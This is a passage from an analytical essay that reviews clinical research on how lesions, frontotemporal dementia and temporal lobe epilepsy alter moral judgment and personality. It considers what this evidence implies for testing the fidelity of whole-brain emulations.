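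Other groups have replicated the main finding. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* cites two such studies, and a third in which vmPFC patients lacked the usual skin response before they endorsed harm. The 2018 review by McCormick and colleagues adds that these patients judge acts mostly by their outcome rather than the intention behind them. They would presumably judge a failed poisoning less harshly than most people do.

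Intelligence was largely intact in Koenigs' patients, with IQs from 84 to 143. But two of the six had low scores for general memory (59 and 74, where the average is 100), and another did badly on two tests of mental control. Their lesions were probably not small. Four patients' lesions came from a burst aneurysm of the anterior communicating artery, which lies beneath the frontal lobes, and two from the removal of a tumour. In *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making following ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021) measured the lesions of 16 patients with aneurysms of the same artery. The lesions averaged 17.5 cubic centimetres, more than one percent of the brain, even though the damage was on one side only.

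### The opposite shift after hippocampal damage

The hippocampus, a structure in each temporal lobe that is essential for forming memories, is closely connected to the vmPFC. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues gave the same stories, with only the American references changed, to 11 healthy men and five men with damage to both hippocampi. Autoimmune inflammation of the brain had caused the damage four to nine years earlier.

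On the 13 difficult dilemmas, the patients agreed to sacrifice one person for several 33.8 percent of the time, compared with 65.0 percent for the healthy men. Patients with vmPFC damage, by contrast, had been more willing than their controls to do so. Most of McCormick's patients said afterwards that they had relied on a gut feeling that harming anybody was wrong. The healthy men said they had felt the same aversion, but had then pictured the consequences and worked out when killing might be excusable. McCormick and colleagues suggest that patients who cannot picture the rescue of the crew respond only to their horror at the shooting.

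This explanation is plausible but uncertain. The patients had stronger skin responses than the controls to every kind of story, including those with no moral question, such as which path to take with a turnip harvester. They may therefore have been tenser throughout. Carl Craver and colleagues (2016) found no such bias in patients whose damage included the hippocampus, but they asked the patients what was morally acceptable rather than what they would do themselves.

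The patients had lost very little tissue. Both hippocampi together had a volume of about 5.5 cubic centimetres in the patients and 6.5 in the healthy men, a difference of slightly less than one cubic centimetre. A scan of the whole brain showed no significant loss of grey matter elsewhere, although a comparison with only five patients could easily miss some. Lost volume also understates the disturbance, because inflammation can impair the cells that survive. All five patients had poor memories, so the study shows that a loss of about a cubic centimetre can accompany a large shift in moral judgment, but not that this can happen with memory intact.

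The healthy baseline also differed between the two studies. McCormick's healthy men approved of the sacrifice almost as often as Koenigs' vmPFC patients did, and roughly twice as often as Koenigs' healthy people. The two healthy groups differed by about as much as either patient group differed from its own controls. Koenigs' controls were men and women from Iowa, while McCormick's were British men tested nine years later, so sex, nationality and period might all contribute. Each study still shows a lesion effect relative to its own controls. But healthy people vary so widely that an emulation could give answers well within the normal range and still judge quite differently from its original.

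### Answers in a laboratory and conduct outside it

Someone who says he would shoot a dying sailor might not do it. Few people face such a choice, and those who do have more information than three screens of text provide. According to IEET, a technology ethics institute, Damasio and his colleagues on the 2007 study stressed that hypothetical answers from so few people cannot predict how anyone would act.

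Their own paper gives a reason for caution about relying on moral dilemmas alone. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A player who cared only about money would accept even a low offer, but vmPFC patients rejected unfair offers unusually often, apparently out of anger. The same kind of damage seems to make people coolly utilitarian about strangers in a story but quick to anger when somebody slights them.

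In another experiment, participants overheard someone talk about a personal tragedy and then played the ultimatum game. According to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, the comparison group gave more money to partners they believed to be suffering, but vmPFC patients did not. This is better evidence about conduct, since participants had to decide how to treat a person they thought was real.

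The 2026 study itself, by Julian Scheffer and three colleagues, did not find that vmPFC patients avoid empathy when they have a choice. Before each of 40 photographs of child refugees, 13 vmPFC patients, 13 patients with other damage and 16 healthy people chose whether to concentrate on the child's feelings or to describe the child's appearance. The vmPFC patients chose feelings 47 percent of the time, the other patients 44 percent and the healthy people 37 percent. In a second task, participants chose between imagining a stranger's reaction to a picture and attending to their own. All three groups chose the stranger's reaction about a third of the time.

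The vmPFC patients were at least as willing as the other participants to try to empathise, which weakens the idea that vmPFC damage simply makes people stop caring. But the groups were so small that the study could detect only fairly large differences, and seven of the 13 patients had damage on one side only. Scheffer and his colleagues did not check whether these patients had trouble with empathy in daily life. They also note that vmPFC patients have a reputation for talking well in the laboratory and behaving badly outside it, as EVR did. Willingness to write about a child's feelings may therefore be a poor guide to how someone treats a distressed spouse.

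In a game used by Manohar and colleagues, players chose between a red and a blue square, then bet between £1 and £20 on their choice. Each colour won either 70 or 30 percent of the time, independently of the other, and the odds changed without warning. A sensible player bets according to how often the chosen colour has been winning. Healthy people were also swayed by their previous bet and by the record of the colour they had not chosen. Both biases were weaker in 16 patients with medial prefrontal damage on one side, which looks like an improvement.

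Another patient, MJ, had vmPFC damage on both sides. He won £114, more than any of the other 49 players, while the healthy players won £14 on average. He picked the winning colour no more often than they did but placed his large bets at better moments. The patients with one-sided damage won only £8 on average despite their weaker biases, so weaker bias alone did not increase their winnings.

MJ did less well in everyday life. He hugged people he hardly knew, could take more than half an hour to choose from a menu, and had outbursts of rage that lasted up to an hour, after which he wondered why his partner was upset. He kept a demanding job throughout. His lesion dated from an assault 29 years earlier that had left him in a coma for two weeks, so he may well have had damage too fine for a scan to show. As Manohar and colleagues acknowledge, this limits what researchers can infer from his case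 about the vmPFC in particular. Still, if an emulation of MJ's former self reproduced the effects of the injury, a developer who tested it with this game might mistake them for an improvement.

### What relatives report

Because laboratory tasks can miss so much of how patients behave, neuropsychologists also ask the people who live with them. *Iowa Scales of Personality Change* (Barrash, 2024) describes a questionnaire that the University of Iowa developed for this purpose. A spouse or other close informant rates 30 characteristics, such as irritability, insensitivity and poor judgment, on a scale from 1 to 7, where 3 is average for people like the patient. The informant rates each characteristic twice, once for the years before the illness and once for the past six months or year. The procedure takes about 75 minutes.

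The score sheet of the Benton Neuropsychology Laboratory (2024) counts a change as an acquired disturbance only if the rating has risen by at least two points and is now 4 or more. This threshold makes sense for doctors, who want to find patients with problems, but it would be too lenient for judging an emulation. An exceptionally patient woman's impatience rating could rise from 1 to 3, which is average, without counting as a disturbance.

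Four of the 30 scales serve as a check on the informant. Brain damage should not make anyone much vainer, more frugal, more manipulative or more driven, so a relative who reports large changes on these scales may be taking a negative view of the patient in general. When two informants independently rated the same 15 patients on an earlier version, their ratings of change agreed moderately well after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 would be perfect). That is good enough to compare groups, but it leaves much doubt about any one patient. Informants also know about the brain damage, and most rate the earlier personality from memory.

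In 2000, Joseph Barrash, Daniel Tranel and Steven Anderson published an early set of results from 57 patients, seven of whom had vmPFC damage on both sides. Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, a rehabilitation hospital in Chicago, has tabulated the results. The table shows the average change that relatives reported, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Characteristic | vmPFC, both sides | Other prefrontal damage | Damage elsewhere |
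|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of initiative | 2.6 (0.5) | 1.0 (1.1) | 0.5 (0.9) |
| Lack of insight | 2.4 (0.5) | 0.3 (1.2) | 0.1 (0.8) |
| Social inappropriateness | 2.4 (0.8) | 0.4 (0.9) | 0.2 (0.7) |
| Irritability | 2.1 (0.4) | 1.4 (1.0) | 0.6 (0.9) |
| Insensitivity | 1.4 (1.0) | 0.1 (1.1) | 0.2 (0.8) |
| Impulsivity | 1.1 (1.6) | 0.6 (0.9) | 0.2 (0.7) |

The contrast in the first three rows is very large for such a small group. Relatives' ratings for initiative and insight vary so little that probably all seven patients had become clearly worse. Impulsivity, which many people think of as the typical result of frontal damage, changed little on average, and the ratings varied widely, so some of the seven can hardly have become more impulsive at all.

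In *Dimensions of personality disturbance after focal brain damage*, Barrash and Asp compared 28 vmPFC patients with 96 patients whose lesions were elsewhere. The vmPFC patients had more disturbed social behaviour and more trouble with decisions, and tended to be less motivated and less emotional. They were not significantly more irascible, and the two groups were about equally distressed. Distress seems to be common after brain injury wherever it occurs, so a study without the second group might have attributed it to vmPFC damage.

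In the largest analysis that Barrash describes, a computer sorted 194 patients with stable lesions by their current ratings, and 98 of them, just over half, fell into a group with normal personalities. The lesions were spread over the whole brain, so we can't tell from this figure how many vmPFC patients had normal personalities, though the proportion was probably lower. The sorting also did not consider patients' earlier personalities, so a patient who had changed from one normal personality to another would count as normal.

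The other 96 had changed in different ways or, in some cases, had perhaps always been difficult. The average rating for impatience was 5.3 in one cluster and 1.8 in another, well below the average for ordinary people. Patients in the first cluster were also irritable and labile, while those in the second were unemotional, withdrawn and poor at planning. Barrash warns that the types overlap and that many patients show a mixture.

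According to their relatives, McCormick's five hippocampal patients had also changed, becoming more dependent and more easily overwhelmed, whereas vmPFC patients had become more irritable. The two groups did not differ significantly on most of the scales, but similar ratings can result from different impairments. For example, a patient who forgets what he meant to do and one who no longer wants to do anything may both score high for lack of initiative.

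### Frontal wounds and aggression

Jordan Grafman and colleagues (1996) used a much larger sample, from the Vietnam Head Injury Study. They compared 279 American veterans with penetrating head wounds to 57 uninjured veterans, and asked both the men and their relatives about the men's aggression. Those with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes scored higher for aggression than both the uninjured men and the men with wounds elsewhere. Most of the aggression was verbal rather than physical.

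This sample has an advantage over most others because the men were selected for their wounds rather than for bad behavior. Combat and its aftermath could make any veteran aggressive, but they should have affected all the groups. The total size of the wound did not predict aggression, which suggests that location matters more than volume. However, penetrating brain wounds are rarely small or clean, so the study provides little evidence about minor damage.

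The change in character may also depend on which hemisphere is damaged. *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports some evidence linking damage to the left frontal lobe with outbursts of anger and violence, and damage to the right with other abnormal social behaviour.

### Damage in childhood

Adults with vmPFC damage usually still know what is right, even when they do not act on it, but people injured as young children may never learn it. Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) described two young adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before the age of 16 months. Both had normal basic intellectual abilities but behaved very badly towards other people, and neither punishment nor treatment had helped. Unlike patients injured as adults, they also reasoned poorly about moral questions. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the damage had interfered with learning moral rules. Two patients are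 too few to establish this, and their behaviour would also have deprived them of friendships and schooling from which other children learn.

A later injury seems to leave more intact. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* (Bahia, Takada and colleagues, 2013) describes a man who was struck on the head by an iron bar at a sawmill when he was nine. He had been well-mannered and an excellent student, but became disobedient and quarrelsome. As an adult he attacked friends over trifles and once punched his teenage son in front of the boy's friends. He kept his job in a public office only because his superiors were tolerant and his family intervened. His IQ was 109, and he recalled stories after a delay better than 85 percent of people.

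Yet he felt guilty about what he did, and had suicidal thoughts after hitting his son. Bahia and colleagues suggest that he had already learned most social rules by age nine, and that the injury mainly impaired his impulse control. His extensive lesion included the orbitofrontal cortex, vmPFC and anterior cingulate on both sides, so they also consider whether the intact parts of his left frontal lobe preserved his sense of guilt.

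An emulation made from an adult's brain would start with what that adult had already learned, so errors in its forward dynamics should resemble adult injuries more than childhood ones. It might know moral rules and still break them. The childhood cases become more relevant if the update rules are wrong and the emulation runs for years, because it would then have to learn about new people and situations with a faulty ability to learn from its mistakes.

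## Loss of social conduct before memory in frontotemporal dementia

Strokes and wounds destroy every cell in a patch of tissue, whereas degenerative diseases can kill some kinds of neuron years before others. Degenerative diseases therefore resemble one likely fault in an emulation more closely, in which modellers give every neuron of a certain type the wrong settings. The most relevant of these diseases is behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD), which usually alters conduct and feeling before it affects memory.

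### The usual course

A recent case report, *Artistic craving in fronto-temporal dementia*, describes Patrick, a physiotherapist respected by his colleagues, who had always been gentle and attentive. At 53 he became restless and talkative. He made jokes with a sexual undertone, devoured ice cream, drank more and stopped looking after himself. Ana, a doctor who was close to him, thought he was depressed. When he was 55, neurologists diagnosed behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD). Soon afterwards one of his own patients accused him of inappropriate behaviour. His planning and his knowledge of words were failing by then, but his visual and spatial abilities were intact.

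Patrick was slightly younger than most patients. Rascovsky, Hodges and colleagues (2011), in *Sensitivity of revised diagnostic criteria for the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia*, collected 176 cases in which pathologists had confirmed the disease after death. Symptoms began at an average age of 58. The patients first saw a specialist about three years later, when they scored an average of 22 out of 30 on a brief test of orientation, memory and language, which indicates mild dementia. They died nearly eight years after the first symptoms.

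The same paper introduced the diagnostic criteria that neurologists still use. A patient has "possible" bvFTD if behaviour or thinking is getting steadily worse and at least three of six features are present. For "probable" bvFTD, the patient must also be coping less well with daily life, and a scan must show shrinkage or low activity in the frontal or anterior temporal lobes. A "definite" diagnosis requires a known mutation or an examination of brain tissue.

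Piguet, Clarke and colleagues counted the six features in 110 consecutive patients with probable bvFTD at a Sydney clinic (*Fourteen years later*, 2025).

| Feature | Examples | Patients who had it |
|---|---|---|
| Apathy or inertia | Loss of drive and interest | 89.1% |
| Loss of sympathy or empathy | Indifference to other people's needs, less personal warmth | 82.7% |
| Disinhibition | Lost manners, rash or careless acts | 80.9% |
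| Changed eating habits | New food preferences, binge eating | 80.9% |
| Repetitive or compulsive behaviour | Rituals, stock phrases | 53% |
| Cognitive profile | Poor planning and mental control, with memory and spatial skills relatively spared | 14.5% |

Apathy was the most common feature, as in Rascovsky's sample. Only eight of the 110 patients had lost both restraint and empathy without also becoming apathetic, so purely reckless patients seem to be rare. A similar fault in an emulation might therefore first appear as a lack of enthusiasm, which developers would probably find less alarming than rudeness.

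### How well the criteria work

Rascovsky and colleagues compared the new criteria with the 1998 set in the 137 of their cases that had enough information. Of these patients, 86 percent met the new criteria for possible bvFTD and 76 percent met those for probable bvFTD. Only 53 percent met the 1998 criteria, which required five features at once and excluded anyone with severe early memory loss. The specialists who reviewed the records knew the study's purpose. Everyone in the study had the disease, so it could measure how many true cases the criteria catch, but not how many other people they wrongly include.

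Urso, Giannoni‐Luza and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of clinical diagnosis of behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, pooled later studies that included patients with and without bvFTD. The criteria for possible bvFTD identified 94 percent of true cases but correctly excluded only 60 percent of the other patients. The criteria for probable bvFTD identified 90 percent of true cases and correctly excluded 85 percent of the others. These estimates are rough because they rest on three and four hospital studies, respectively. Most of the mistakes involved Alzheimer's disease or psychiatric disorders.

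Some people behave like bvFTD patients for years and never decline. Neurologists call them phenocopies, and Urso and colleagues list them among the problems that still need research. Their conduct might come from a psychiatric illness, from lifelong traits that relatives only began to notice late, or from a disturbance that scans don't detect. Until the cause is known, these cases neither support nor undermine the link between neuron loss and the loss of social conduct. Because of phenocopies, studies of living patients probably include some people who do not have the disease, especially when the diagnosis is only "possible".

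The claim that memory is spared needs more qualification. Of the 120 patients in Rascovsky's sample with clear ratings for cognition, 89 had good memory relative to their planning and mental control, so a patient could have a poor memory and still be counted among the 89. Fifteen of the full sample of 137 had severe memory loss early on. Piguet and colleagues gave their patients in Sydney a fixed set of tests and found memory problems in 69 of 110. Some of the difference must come from the method, since Rascovsky's reviewers judged old records. The Sydney patients had also been ill for more than four years on average.

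Eight of the 27 Sydney patients whose brains pathologists later examined had Alzheimer's disease rather than the diseases that normally cause bvFTD. Those eight did not differ noticeably from the rest in cognition or any other clinical respect, so Alzheimer's disease does not appear to explain the memory problems. Piguet and colleagues therefore propose that doctors stop requiring spared memory and spatial skill for the cognitive feature, and add poor social functioning as a separate feature.

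Fourteen of the Sydney patients, about one in eight, had no measurable deficit in planning, memory or spatial skill. They are the best evidence in this group that damage can change character and spare the intellect. By the time of diagnosis, a typical patient has declined in both, so the claim that character changed first depends largely on what relatives remember.

Earlier diagnosis would help settle the order of events. Doctors can detect Alzheimer's disease with scans and laboratory tests, but Urso and colleagues report that no equally good markers exist for frontotemporal dementia. Piguet and colleagues mention growing interest in a phase before the full syndrome, but note that nobody has agreed how large a change in behaviour should count. Researchers know least about this phase, when the damage is smallest.

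### From misfolded proteins to missing neurons

The disease begins when a protein in brain cells misfolds and forms clumps. The protein is usually tau or TDP-43, and occasionally FUS. Inherited mutations account for some cases. Rascovsky and colleagues found such mutations in 23 of the 104 patients they could screen, and the cause in the other patients is mostly unknown. Researchers also do not know whether TDP-43 harms neurons because the clumps are toxic or because the cell has too little working protein.

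The anterior cingulate cortex and the frontal part of the insula are usually the first regions to shrink. Both are hubs of a network that helps regulate the body and produce social emotions. Damage there fits the early symptoms better than forgetfulness, since memory relies on the hippocampus, which lies elsewhere.

These two regions also contain most of the brain's von Economo neurons, which the neurologist Constantin von Economo described in 1925. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2006) describes them as large, cigar-shaped cells with very few dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. They send signals outside their own region. Among them are fork cells, which have a forked dendrite at the top.

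Seeley and colleagues (2006), in *Early frontotemporal dementia targets neurons unique to apes and humans*, counted von Economo neurons in slices of anterior cingulate cortex from seven people with frontotemporal dementia, five with Alzheimer's disease and seven with no neurological illness. The frontotemporal patients had 74 percent fewer per slice than the healthy people, and many of the surviving cells were misshapen. A general loss of neurons did not explain the difference. The Alzheimer's patients had normal numbers of von Economo neurons, although the same tissue was full of the tangles typical of their disease.

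Seven brains are a small sample, and a count per slice can mislead if the tissue has shrunk. In *von Economo neurones are selectively targeted in frontotemporal dementia*, Santillo, Nilsson and Englund (2013) examined 21 patients with bvFTD, ten with Alzheimer's disease and ten people without dementia, and counted von Economo neurons per 10,000 neighbouring neurons. This ratio would have stayed the same if all the cells had died at the same rate, but it had fallen by 53 percent in the 13 patients whose brains showed only early damage.

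Other work supports the idea that these cells are especially vulnerable. *Neurons selectively targeted in frontotemporal dementia* (2019) reports that clumps of TDP-43 form early and disproportionately in von Economo neurons and fork cells. Patients who have lost more of these cells in the right frontal insula also tend to have worse behavioural symptoms.

*The pathogenesis of cingulate atrophy in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* reports that von Economo neurons make up only 1 to 2 percent of the neurons in their layer of the anterior cingulate cortex. Losing 74 percent of them would therefore remove about 1 percent of the neurons in one layer of one region. The paper argues against the theory on this basis, saying that so few cells cannot account for such severe and early shrinkage. This objection is fair for shrinkage but weaker for behaviour, since a small number of cells might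 carry signals on which many others depend. It also means that patients with bvFTD have lost a great deal besides von Economo neurons, so no patient can show what losing these cells alone would do.

### A model that gets one cell type wrong

Scans show few of a neuron's electrical properties, so the builders of a human emulation would probably have to assign thresholds and leak rates by cell type, based on measurements from other brains. If they mistook von Economo neurons for ordinary pyramidal neurons, the most common excitatory cells in the cortex, every von Economo neuron in the emulation would have the same wrong settings. This error would be systematic, so it would push many neurons in the same direction and not cancel out, but it would barely affect a measure of fidelity averaged over the whole brain.

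The modellers would also have little data on von Economo neurons. *Evolutionary appearance of von Economo's neurons in the mammalian cerebral cortex* (Cauda, Geminiani and Vercelli, 2014) lists humans, great apes, macaques, whales and elephants among the animals that have them, so Seeley's title, which limits them to apes and humans, is out of date. Mice are not on the list, so the many measurements from mouse cortex would not cover these neurons.

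Whether such an error would alter character depends on what the cells do, and *The Organization of the Primate Insular Cortex* describes their exact function as still unclear. The idea that they serve social life is based partly on their presence in large-brained social animals, which is suggestive at best. Their loss in bvFTD is better evidence, though there are several reasons to doubt that the loss causes the symptoms.

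Von Economo neurons are not the only neurons that die in bvFTD. Gami‐Patel, van Dijken and colleagues (2019), in *Von Economo neurons are part of a larger neuronal population*, studied 16 patients whose bvFTD came from a mutation in the gene *C9orf72*. The disease affected both the von Economo neurons and the nearby pyramidal neurons that share a particular receptor component with them. The early symptoms might therefore come from damage to the pyramidal neurons, which attracted less attention because they are less distinctive under a microscope.

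The loss of von Economo neurons may also depend on the protein involved. *The severity of behavioural symptoms in FTD*, a study of 66 brains, found that patients with TDP-43 or FUS disease had fewer of these neurons than healthy people, but the 24 patients with tau disease did not. Seeley and colleagues had found losses regardless of the protein, and Santillo and colleagues had found them in every patient, but both used smaller samples. If the newer result is right, people can develop frontotemporal dementia while keeping most of these cells. Across all the donors, those with fewer of the cells had more severe early symptoms, but a more aggressive disease might well cause both.

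In a minority of patients, Alzheimer's disease begins with changes in behaviour that resemble bvFTD. Singleton, Pijnenburg and colleagues (2022), in *The behavioral variant of Alzheimer’s disease does not show a selective loss*, found no selective loss of von Economo neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex of such patients. Similar behaviour can evidently arise without that loss. The loss may still be a cause in bvFTD, because the two diseases may produce the behaviour in different ways.

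The analogy with an emulation is also imperfect because the disease destroys neurons, while an emulated neuron with the wrong threshold would still pass on some signals correctly. This might make the effect milder than in the disease. But Hebb's view of his patient K.M., that diseased tissue can do more harm than missing tissue, suggests the effect could be worse. The evidence on von Economo neurons justifies checking a rare cell type separately, but it is too weak to predict what would happen if an emulation got those cells wrong.

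### Theft, trespass and indifference

The changes in bvFTD can lead patients to break the law. Liljegren, Naasan and colleagues (2015), in *Criminal Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, reviewed the medical records of 2,397 patients at a San Francisco memory clinic. They found criminal behaviour in 37.4 percent of the 171 patients with bvFTD and 7.7 percent of the 545 with Alzheimer's disease. The figure was 27 percent for the semantic variant of primary progressive aphasia, a related disease in which patients lose the meanings of words, and 20 percent for Huntington's disease.

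According to the medical news site MDedge, the bvFTD patients' offences included theft, traffic violations, sexual advances, trespassing and urinating in public. The Alzheimer's patients were more likely to break traffic laws because of their failing cognition. A German review, *Criminal behavior in frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimerʼs disease*, gives the example of Alzheimer's patients who forget to pay. An observer who saw two people leave a shop without paying might not realise that one had forgotten to pay and the other no longer cared. Someone who tested an emulation by counting broken rules would have the same difficulty.

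The San Francisco study probably overstates the gap between the diseases. Doctors diagnose bvFTD partly by disinhibition, so an offence makes the diagnosis more likely. Families may also have gone to a specialist clinic because of an arrest or a scandal. The records are incomplete, and doctors may have asked more about conduct when they suspected bvFTD.

A Swedish study by Liljegren, Landqvist Waldö and colleagues (2019), *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, addresses part of this problem because it classified patients by what pathologists found after death. According to the review *Neurodegenerative Disorders in Criminal Offending and Cognitive Decline Among Aging Inmates*, criminal behaviour occurred in 42 percent of patients with frontotemporal dementia and 14.9 percent of those with Alzheimer's disease. Among the offenders, 82 and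 53.3 percent respectively offended more than once. The gap between the diseases is narrower than in San Francisco but still large. Socially inappropriate behaviour differed much less, at 74.8 and 56.4 percent, so it is a poor sign on its own of which disease a patient has.

Among the frontotemporal patients, criminal behaviour was much more strongly associated with TDP-43 and other non-tau proteins than with tau. The study of 66 brains found the same pattern for the loss of von Economo neurons. The two results fit together well, but they come from separate studies, and other differences between the proteins might explain both.

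Most patients with frontotemporal dementia are not violent. Liljegren's doctoral thesis concludes that physical aggression is more frequent in Alzheimer's disease. *Criminal minds in dementia*, a meta-analysis, finds that people with dementia break the law more often than the general population early in the disease, before diagnosis, and less often afterwards. Family supervision and growing apathy may each explain some of the fall. Before diagnosis, patients can still drive, work and handle money, so those with a weakened conscience have more opportunities to do harm. A newly built emulation with good test scores would have similar opportunities if its conscience were weakened.

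### New convictions and new clothes

Other patients break no law but acquire new values. Bruce Miller and colleagues (2001) searched the records of 72 patients with frontotemporal dementia for a dramatic change in the self, such as new political or religious convictions or a new way of dressing. They found seven such patients, and in six the disease had mainly affected the right frontal lobe. This suggests that the side of the damage matters, although seven cases from old records can't establish how common such changes are.

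*Neuroanatomical and cellular degeneration associated with a social disorder*, a later paper, describes two more patients who developed new and rigid beliefs. One built a system of values around positivity and the physical and behavioural features of pigs. The other developed compulsive projects with themes of positivity and spirituality. The first patient's temporal lobes had shrunk mostly on the left, and the second's frontal and temporal lobes mostly on the right, which makes it less likely that such changes depend simply on the right hemisphere. Examination after death found severe loss of neurons in the front of the temporal lobes, so neither patient's brain damage was small by then.

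A new political or religious belief is harder to classify as damage than shoplifting is, because healthy people also change their politics and religion. Patrick, who began wearing decorated hats he had made, might simply have discovered a talent. In an emulation, such a change would still be an error, and it would be hard to detect because a patient or an emulation can often give reasons for a new belief.

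### Whether relatives still see the same person

Philosophers have often held that memory makes someone the same person over time. Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, asked what patients' families think. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*, they recruited 248 people with a relative who had frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). ALS mainly affects movement, so it served as a control for the strain of having a seriously ill relative.

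The participants reported how much the patient's identity seemed to have changed and what kinds of decline they had noticed. Strohminger and Nichols used structural equation models to estimate how strongly each kind of decline predicted perceived identity change, controlling for the others. Damage to moral traits was by far the strongest predictor, while memory loss had no measurable effect. Accordingly, frontotemporal dementia disrupted perceived identity more than the other two diseases did.

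Finding no measurable effect does not prove there is none, but a separate study supports the same conclusion. In *Are spousal carers’ perceptions of continuity and discontinuity within the relationship*, husbands and wives of people with dementia rated how much their relationship still felt like the same one. Their ratings did not correlate with the patient's memory problems. The paper suggests that spouses see changes such as aggression as more out of character than memory problems.

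The survey answers are hard to interpret because a cruel or indifferent patient hurts the person filling in the questionnaire. "He is not the man I married" may express grief or anger as much as a judgment about identity. The line between moral and other traits is also unclear. *Putting your money where your self is* notes that one earlier study counted conscientiousness as a moral trait, though psychologists usually treat it as part of personality. *The moral self and moral duties*, which used imaginary brain transplants, notes that its design could not fully separate whether someone is the same person from how similar he is. This last problem is less serious for emulation, because fidelity is itself a matter of similarity.

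Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion for an individual emulation mentions memories and skills, but relatives seem to care more about moral traits. A project that tried to preserve every memory might therefore satisfy its engineers but produce an emulation that the family did not recognise as the same person.

Relatives would be slow to notice a change in personality, however. The relatives Strohminger and Nichols surveyed already knew the diagnosis. Patients often don't notice the change themselves, so noticing it early depends on other people. Ana, a doctor, at first mistook Patrick's dementia for depression. In Rascovsky's sample, about three years passed between the first symptoms and the first specialist examination.

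## New religious, writing and artistic drives after temporal lobe changes

Most of the patients described so far had lost something, such as tact, initiative or concern for others. Brain damage can also add a disposition, as in the journalist who became a food columnist after his stroke, or Patrick, who took to decorating hats. The two can be hard to tell apart, since a man who writes all day may have acquired a passion for writing or lost the ability to stop. But the difference matters when testing an emulation, because most tests measure lost abilities, and a new enthusiasm may not lower any score.

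### The Geschwind syndrome

The longest-running debate about added dispositions concerns temporal lobe epilepsy, in which seizures start in one or both temporal lobes. Between seizures, scalp recordings often show spikes, brief bursts of abnormal activity. In *The interictal behavior syndrome of temporal lobe epilepsy* (1975), the neurologists Stephen Waxman and Norman Geschwind described traits that many of these patients show between seizures: altered sexual behaviour, religiosity, and a tendency to write or draw at length, sometimes compulsively. They thought the spikes provided a physical basis for the traits. Doctors now call the pattern Geschwind syndrome and the compulsive writing hypergraphia.

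*Hypergraphia in temporal lobe epilepsy* (Kalamangalam, 2009) describes a woman of 44 whose symptoms began when she was 11. While in hospital for tests, she spent much of the day writing a letter to her husband. When she went home, it was 29 pages long, with writing crammed into the margins, and still unfinished. A scan showed scarring of the right hippocampus. The visible damage was small, at most about three cubic centimetres, but her seizures disturbed both temporal lobes. Because her epilepsy began in childhood, there was no earlier adult personality to compare with her current one.

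The comparison is easier in a 40-year-old man who became intensely religious after he stopped taking his epilepsy medication. Garcia-Santibanez and Sarva (2015), in *Isolated Hyperreligiosity in a Patient with Temporal Lobe Epilepsy*, report that he returned to his usual self once he resumed the medication. But his case may have little to do with lasting character. Some patients have religious experiences during or after a seizure, and these can be temporary, like the seizure itself. Estimates of how many people with epilepsy have such experiences range from 0.3 to 3.1 percent.

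### Questionnaires and comparison groups

In *Quantitative Analysis of Interictal Behavior in Temporal Lobe Epilepsy* (1977), David Bear and Paul Fedio tried to measure the syndrome. They compared patients whose seizures started in one temporal lobe with healthy people and with patients who had neuromuscular disorders. Participants filled in a questionnaire about 18 of their own traits, and observers filled in an equivalent version about each participant. The epilepsy patients described themselves as humourless, dependent and obsessional. Observers distinguished them partly by their circumstantiality, a habit of giving many needless details before reaching the point.

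The neuromuscular patients controlled for the strain of a chronic illness, but the study had no comparison group with another kind of epilepsy or a psychiatric disorder. In 1982 Bear, Levin and colleagues included both groups. Their interviewers did not know the diagnoses, and the patients with temporal lobe epilepsy still stood out for their religious and philosophical interests, deepened emotions, circumstantiality and desire for company. This result is much better evidence for a distinctive pattern. But these patients were all in hospital for psychiatric treatment, so they may not have been typical of people with temporal lobe epilepsy.

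Later results were less favourable. *Comparison of personality characteristics on the bear-fedio inventory between patients with epilepsy* (2012) compared 41 people with temporal lobe epilepsy to 37 with psychogenic seizures, which look like epileptic seizures but do not come from epileptic activity in the brain. Both groups had similarly raised scores on Bear and Fedio's questionnaire. They differed only in hypergraphia, with more of the epilepsy patients reporting at least one symptom of it. People with psychogenic seizures often have psychological troubles, so similar scores could have different causes in the two groups. Even so, doctors cannot identify temporal lobe epilepsy from a high score if patients without it score just as high.

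*A critical and descriptive approach to interictal behavior* (2012), which used a related questionnaire, found that depression affected the scores, mainly those for emotionality and reduced sexual interest. Patients with epilepsy on the right side had a stronger sense of personal destiny than those with epilepsy on the left, who were sadder. But comparing many traits will usually produce one or two such differences by chance.

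Defenders of the syndrome have also narrowed their claim. Blumer (1999), in *Evidence supporting the temporal lobe epilepsy personality syndrome*, still considered the traits distinctive but conceded that they are subtle in most patients. He described patients as serious, highly ethical and spiritual, and called this a positive change.

The dispute continues, and *Exploring the Neural Pathways of Faith*, a recent review, still presents intense religiosity as one of the most striking phenomena in temporal lobe epilepsy. Some patients clearly do write compulsively or become absorbed in religion, but researchers have not shown that these traits form a syndrome specific to this epilepsy. The evidence for a specific link is strongest for hypergraphia, or compulsive writing.

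Research on other diseases has found a similar pattern. *Behavioural subphenotypes and their anatomic correlates in neurodegenerative disease* reports a statistical search for symptoms that tend to occur together. One cluster combined hypergraphia, compulsive puzzle-solving, solitaire and excessive attention to detail, and was linked to temporal lobe damage. Dogmatism was only moderately associated with this cluster, and reduced sexual interest hardly at all.

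### Religion and emotion in right temporal dementia

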